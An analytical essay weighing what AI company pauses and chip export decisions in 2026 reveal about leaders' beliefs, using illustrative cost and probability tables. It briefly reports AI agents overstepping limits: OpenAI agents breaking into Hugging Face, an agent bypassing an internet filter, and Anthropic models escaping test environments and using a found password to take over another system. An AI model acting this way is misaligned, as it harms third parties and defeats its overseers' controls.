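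How strongly Trump's approval of the chip sales suggests that he doubted the superweapon belief depends on how much he thought the chips would help China. Suppose the revenue and goodwill were worth $10 billion to the United States, and the sales would raise China's chance of finishing first by five percentage points in a race worth $1 trillion. If the superweapon belief is true, the sales do $50 billion of harm, so a president who approves them gives the belief a probability of at most 20%. But if he thinks China would otherwise buy nearly as much computing power from Huawei, the sales might raise its chance by only one point. The harm would then be $10 billion, and his approval would be consistent with any probability.

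American officials had argued that sales would hold Huawei back. In July 2025, after the government reversed a ban on a much weaker chip, the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. That comes close to stating the general-purpose belief. He also linked the reversal to negotiations over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. The trade motive is strong enough that the decision to sell would be weak evidence of the belief without his explanation, but he had an obvious interest in making a concession sound like a strategy.

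American agencies followed different policies on chip sales to China. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department publicised a case against a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China. The federal prosecutor in charge said that the country that controlled such chips would control AI, and that the country that controlled AI would control the future. Prosecutors have a reason to make their cases sound important, just as Commerce has a reason to help exporters.

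The restriction on Blackwell does better on the test of persistence. The Biden administration introduced controls on the best chips, and Trump kept them for Blackwell in December even as he dropped them for the H200 and criticised his predecessor's approach. He gave up possible revenue, and Nvidia wanted to sell. This suggests that a belief in the value of a computing lead had spread beyond one group of officials. He may also have been saving Blackwell for a later bargain, since in August 2025 he had said he might allow the sale of a weakened version. If his administration licenses Blackwell once Rubin is widely available, the restriction will look more like a routine of selling the previous generation of chips than a judgement about what AI can do.

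## A worked case: the training delays of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice after its models misbehaved and then shelved a release, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Anthropic said that no incident had forced it to. A pause in training distinguishes the hazard belief from the superweapon belief better than most acts do, so these delays should be better evidence than another data centre. How much better they are depends on what the companies gave up and whether the delays happened as described.

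### OpenAI's pauses

In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

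The September pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which the models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), the Associated Press instead attributed the pause to incidents over the summer.

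OpenAI's likely motive depends on the cause. One query to a chatbot does little harm, so if that query led OpenAI to stop most work with its best models, the company was probably worried about what they might do next. If the cause was the government websites, OpenAI also had officials to placate, which would concern any company, even one that sold accounting software.

A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company with the limited-impact belief would probably have held this model back too. OpenAI may also have lost little by shelving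 it. thezvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written soon after Anthropic published its prospectus.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day rule

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It had therefore moved the start of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei puts the delay at "at least six weeks" and denies that any incident, or credible concern about one, was the reason. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

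Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one during testing. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

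Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to make later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It can use the model immediately for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment.

News reports differed on what had happened. The Business Times wrote that Anthropic had delayed the release of a new model, while NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that it had paused training. Amodei described the milder step of postponing a run that had not begun. Postponing a run usually costs less than stopping one halfway, because the company can plan other work for the chips.

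### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches' main objection is therefore that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. But Anthropic had told investors about a delay five weeks before the essay.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | "More than a month" | At least six weeks |
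| Reason | Preventing theft of model weights and intellectual property | Preventing theft of weights, and improving alignment |
| What Anthropic stressed | Lost revenue and lost ground to competitors | A higher standard of safety |
| Main readers | Investors | Lawmakers and the public |

*Compiled from NDTV, Tech Trenches and StanislavKrym.*

Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. The early disclosure also shows that Anthropic chose the delay before anyone voted in the November midterm elections. This weakens the explanation that it made a visible sacrifice to impress the winning Democrats, whose victories made AI legislation more likely.

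In October Anthropic wrote in the past tense about delaying a run that, according to the essay, was not due until November. Presumably it had decided on the delay but had not yet lost the time. It could also have delayed the same run twice, in which case the total delay is longer than six weeks. The estimates that follow assume a single six-week delay.

The reasons differ more than the dates. Protecting weights is compatible with all four beliefs. Improving alignment fits the hazard belief much better than the others, but press accounts of the prospectus mention only theft. The reason that best supports the hazard belief therefore comes from the essay. A false statement is less risky there than in a prospectus, although shareholders can also sue the head of a listed company for deceiving them elsewhere.

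A company can really delay training and still misstate its reason. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of their training anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Another commenter answered that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside would expose it. That risk would deter a company from inventing a delay. It would be less likely to deter a company from claiming a noble reason for a pause that suited it anyway, because most employees would not know why managers had picked the date.

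METR, an independent organization, may have been close enough to check. According to Tech Trenches, it worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which probably covers the weeks when the company decided on the delay. However, METR was there to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The 14-day rule is harder to verify than the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not said whether anyone checks which jobs use a new model during the two weeks, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Some research is hard to classify, since a method for catching mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable.

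For OpenAI, the reverse is true. Outsiders can be confident about the incident because Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and METR later investigated what the agents had done. But outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how long the pauses lasted and what they covered.

### What the delay cost

Anthropic's computing bill is $70.7 billion for the year from 30 September, or about $8.1 billion for six weeks. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it starts the run, and it can use the chips for other research or for customers, so the bill doesn't measure the cost of the delay.

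The profit lost by selling a better model six weeks later is a more sensible measure of the delay's cost. An analyst quoted in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* thought Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. Suppose the next model would add between $10 billion and $80 billion a year in revenue. The low figure is slightly more than those two months of growth, and the high figure would roughly double the company's revenue. If Anthropic keeps half of that added revenue as profit, a six-week delay costs it between $0.6 billion and $4.6 billion.

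Several benefits reduce this gross cost. Researchers can use the six extra weeks to improve their methods before the run starts, which recovers some of the lost time. If a theft of the new model would cost Anthropic $20 billion, and the extra security work makes a theft less likely by two percentage points, that work is worth $0.4 billion whatever the company believes about AI. Reducing the chance of a $10 billion legal judgment by one point is worth another $0.1 billion. Goodwill among customers, recruits and lawmakers is the hardest benefit to price. The table shows how three analysts might do the calculation: a sceptic who doubts Anthropic's sincerity, a believer who trusts it, and someone in between.

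| In billions of dollars | Sceptic | Middle | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue the new model would add | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Profit lost through the delay | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Recovered because research continued | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Value of better-protected weights | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Lower liability | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Goodwill | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Net cost** | **−0.6** | **0.4** | **3.5** |

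*Illustrative figures.*

On the sceptic's estimate the delay pays for itself, so it implies nothing about what Anthropic's leaders believe. The other two estimates of net cost imply a minimum probability that the leaders assign to a catastrophe. Suppose they value avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion and expect the delay to prevent one in every thousand. The delay is then worth $10 billion to them if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. They must therefore think a catastrophe is at least 4% likely on the middle estimate, and at least 35% likely on the believer's. The highest figure Amodei has given is 25%, so the believer has to suppose either that he expects the delay to prevent more than one in a thousand catastrophes, or that it cost less than the believer estimated.

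The table leaves out the cost of employees changing jobs, which is how much more they would have been worth in their old jobs. If the difference is $1 million a year each, moving 150 of them costs $150 million a year. Anthropic has $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee, according to thezvi, but multiplying that by 100 would badly overstate the cost, because most of the revenue comes from models that already exist.

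The 14-day rule also requires little sacrifice from Anthropic, at least for now. If a new model would make research 10% faster than its predecessor, Anthropic would lose about a day and a half of progress by going two weeks without it.

Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, he has a point, since six weeks is nearly half of it. Each of those weeks would also matter more if Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, as METR found. But OpenAI had just lost several weeks to its own pauses, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank by less than six weeks. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, suggests that Chinese developers had also become less of a threat, because the American companies had made their models harder to distil.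 Anthropic thus seems to have slowed down when a delay would hurt its competitive position less than usual.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose on the day the essay appeared, and Tech Trenches concluded that "the market did not read six weeks as a cost". Reports of the rise range from about 7% to 15.9%, mostly because they use prices from different times of day. The shares closed at $91.88 on the previous Friday. They opened on Monday at $96.62 and soon reached $98.85, up 7.6%, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. The Business Times reported a gain of more than 10% during trading. The shares closed at $106.45, 15.9% above Friday's close.

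Several other things could explain the rise.

- The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliges funds that track them to buy the shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) relays an estimate that index funds could account for purchases of up to 30% of the shares by the end of the year.
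- Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, gives this as the largest of several causes.
- The shares were recovering from a slump. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026).
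- They had already gained about 11% on the Friday and were up more than 3% before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), published 14 minutes before Lotz's report on the essay.

The index explanation is weaker than it looks, because MSCI had announced the change 11 days earlier and traders had time to buy ahead of the funds. SpaceX also fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). The wider market explains little, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite rose by only 1.45% on 30 November.

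A simpler reason to ignore the price is that the delay's estimated effect on it is too small to detect. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, counting those it has promised to issue, so even the believer's net cost of $3.5 billion comes to 19 cents a share, and the middle estimate to 2 cents. On 30 November the price rose by $14.57. Investors had also known about most of the delay since October, so the price should already have included whatever they thought it would cost. The two MarketBeat pages were both written automatically on the same day, but one classifies the delay as bad news and the other as neutral.

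The analyst wants to know what Anthropic's leaders expected to lose when they decided, in October or earlier. They could not have known then how the shares would move at the end of November. They had some reason to want good news by that time, because up to 303 million restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, but announcing a product delay is an unlikely way to generate it.

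### Pausing after an incident

After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, almost any company would stop and look for the fault. Suppose that OpenAI's two pauses and the shelved model delayed products worth $10–40 billion a year in sales by one to three months, and that OpenAI would have kept half of the sales as profit. The delays then cost it between $0.4 billion and $5 billion. If stopping made another incident 20 percentage points less likely, and such an incident would cost $10 billion in damages, penalties and lost customers, OpenAI's expected saving was $2 billion. A company that cared only about money might well have done the same.

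Without an incident, a company has less to gain by pausing, because its leaders have no new evidence of a problem and face no investigation. Fewer companies that don't fear AI would pause under those conditions, so a pause reveals more about what the company believes. But an incident also makes a pause easier to believe, because outsiders can see when and why it happened. We can therefore be more certain that OpenAI's pauses happened as described, though Anthropic's delay would be better evidence of belief if outsiders could confirm it.

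The two companies differ less than Amodei implies in his essay. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. One model found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

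That pause, like OpenAI's, was a response to an incident. Amodei denies only that the later delay in pretraining was one. He may be right, but the people who chose the delay knew about the escapes and had watched OpenAI deal with worse. An analyst should treat the delay as not prompted by an incident, while allowing that a company without that history might not have chosen it.

### Putting numbers on the acts

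The next table gives the middle analyst's guesses about how likely each act was. Each column describes leaders whose training decisions depend mainly on one belief. For every act after the first, the analyst takes the company's earlier acts as given, to allow for causes the acts share.

| Act | Superweapon belief | General-purpose belief | Hazard belief | Limited-impact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
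| OpenAI pauses in August | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| It pauses again in September | 60% | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| It shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 70% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | 15% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| It adopts the 14-day rule | 30% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

*Illustrative figures.*

Anthropic's delay gets a probability of 15% under the superweapon belief. Losing six weeks would hurt a company that wanted to win a race, but less than having its best model stolen, and theft was the reason Anthropic gave investors. The 14-day rule gets only 30%, because it slows research without preventing theft.

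Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the probability of a company's whole set of acts. The sceptic and the believer would guess different probabilities. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the probability of the acts under that belief. The second is the probability of the belief given the acts, if all four beliefs started at 25%.

| Company and analyst | Superweapon belief | General-purpose belief | Hazard belief | Limited-impact belief |
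|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sceptic | 76% → 24% | 80% → 25% | 84% → 26% | 80% → 25% |
| OpenAI, middle | 17% → 12% | 34% → 23% | 61% → 42% | 34% → 23% |
| OpenAI, believer | 8% → 7% | 20% → 17% | 70% → 59% | 20% → 17% |
| Anthropic, sceptic | 12% → 20% | 15% → 25% | 18% → 30% | 15% → 25% |
| Anthropic, middle | 4.5% → 15% | 4% → 13% | 18% → 59% | 4% → 13% |
| Anthropic, believer | 2% → 10% | 1% → 5% | 16% → 80% | 1% → 5% |

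Using the middle figures, the likelihood ratio for the hazard belief over the limited-impact belief is 4.5 for Anthropic's acts and 1.8 for OpenAI's. Most of that difference comes from the incidents. The ratios for the hazard belief over the superweapon belief are almost the same, 4 for Anthropic and 3.6 for OpenAI, because a company racing to win has a reason to keep going even after an accident.

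The three analysts of Anthropic give similar estimates, 16–18%, of the chance that a frightened company would have acted this way. They disagree about how many companies with the limited-impact belief would have done the same. The sceptic says 15%, and the believer says 1%. They differ over the natural gap between training runs, the value of goodwill and how hard it would be to fake the delay, so more evidence of Amodei's general sincerity would not settle the disagreement.

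Allowing for dependence lowered the estimate for OpenAI. If the middle analyst had treated OpenAI's three acts as independent and given each the same figures as the August pause, the probability of the hazard belief would have been 51% instead of 42%. Someone asking whether American AI companies in general are afraid should not multiply the two companies' results together either, because Anthropic made its decision after OpenAI's incidents and under the same public pressure, and OpenAI's pauses had reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by delaying.

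The four columns also leave out the combination of hazard and superweapon beliefs that Amodei seems to hold. Holding both would give him two reasons to protect the weights and one reason not to wait long, which fits what Anthropic did.

### Whether six weeks is too little

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, does not dispute that Anthropic delayed the run, but argues that the delay hardly matters. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

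He is more impressed by the 14-day rule, which got less attention. In the model, if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. That is several times the effect of the six-week delay, but it depends on Anthropic continuing an experiment through the years when breaking the rule would be most tempting.

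Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. By comparison, a six-week delay looks too short for a danger that Amodei has put at 10% or more, and an analyst could take this as evidence that he does not believe the figure.

RogerDearnaley gives the best answer to this in a comment. Suppose Amodei thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic keeps its lead, but only a 60% chance if a less careful company takes the lead. If a six-week delay would raise the 80% to 81% and carry a 2% risk of losing the lead, the overall chance of a good outcome would rise to 80.6%, so the delay would be worthwhile. If a six-month stop would raise the 80% to 85% but carry a 50% risk of losing the lead, the overall chance would fall to 72.5%. A very frightened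 leader who reasoned this way would therefore accept the six-week delay but refuse the six-month stop.

The weak point of this defence is that it depends on Amodei's opinion of his own company. A founder who simply wanted to win would find it convenient to believe that his rivals were more dangerous. Another commenter, Afterimage, suspects that Amodei thinks the risk of disaster is very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first. If so, he mostly fears other people's AI, which is quite different from the hazard belief. The short delay is little evidence against a fear of careless competitors, but it is better evidence against a belief that advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe no matter who builds it, since someone who believed that would have no reason to protect Anthropic's lead.

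### What to watch for

Anthropic could easily settle the original date by showing an embedded evaluator its schedules and chip reservations from before October and letting the evaluator publish a dated confirmation. If the November start appears in those records, a natural gap between runs becomes a much less plausible explanation. A refusal would count slightly against Anthropic, though companies have commercial reasons to keep such plans private.

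January will be more informative than November was. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the security and alignment work was not good enough. An extension while OpenAI was releasing new models would be a greater sacrifice than the first six weeks and would be hard to explain as publicity. The critics' account becomes more plausible if the run starts on time and Anthropic never explains what standard it had to meet, or if Anthropic's next model arrives no later than usual.

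The 14-day rule will become a real test when a competitor overtakes Anthropic while Anthropic has a better model of its own that it may not yet use for research. If Anthropic published a log of which jobs used the model, outsiders could see whether it had kept the rule. At OpenAI, the most useful observation would be a pause that no incident had prompted. It would also help to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra's successor had to pass the test that GPT-6.1 failed, or an easier one.

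None of this would answer Lifland's complaint, which is about size. To answer it, an analyst has to wait until stopping is less risky for Anthropic, either because its lead has become very long or because the other leading developers, including the Chinese ones, have also agreed to stop. Amodei would then no longer have his reason for refusing a longer pause, and if he still refused, it would be hard to keep believing that fear of his competitors had been the obstacle.
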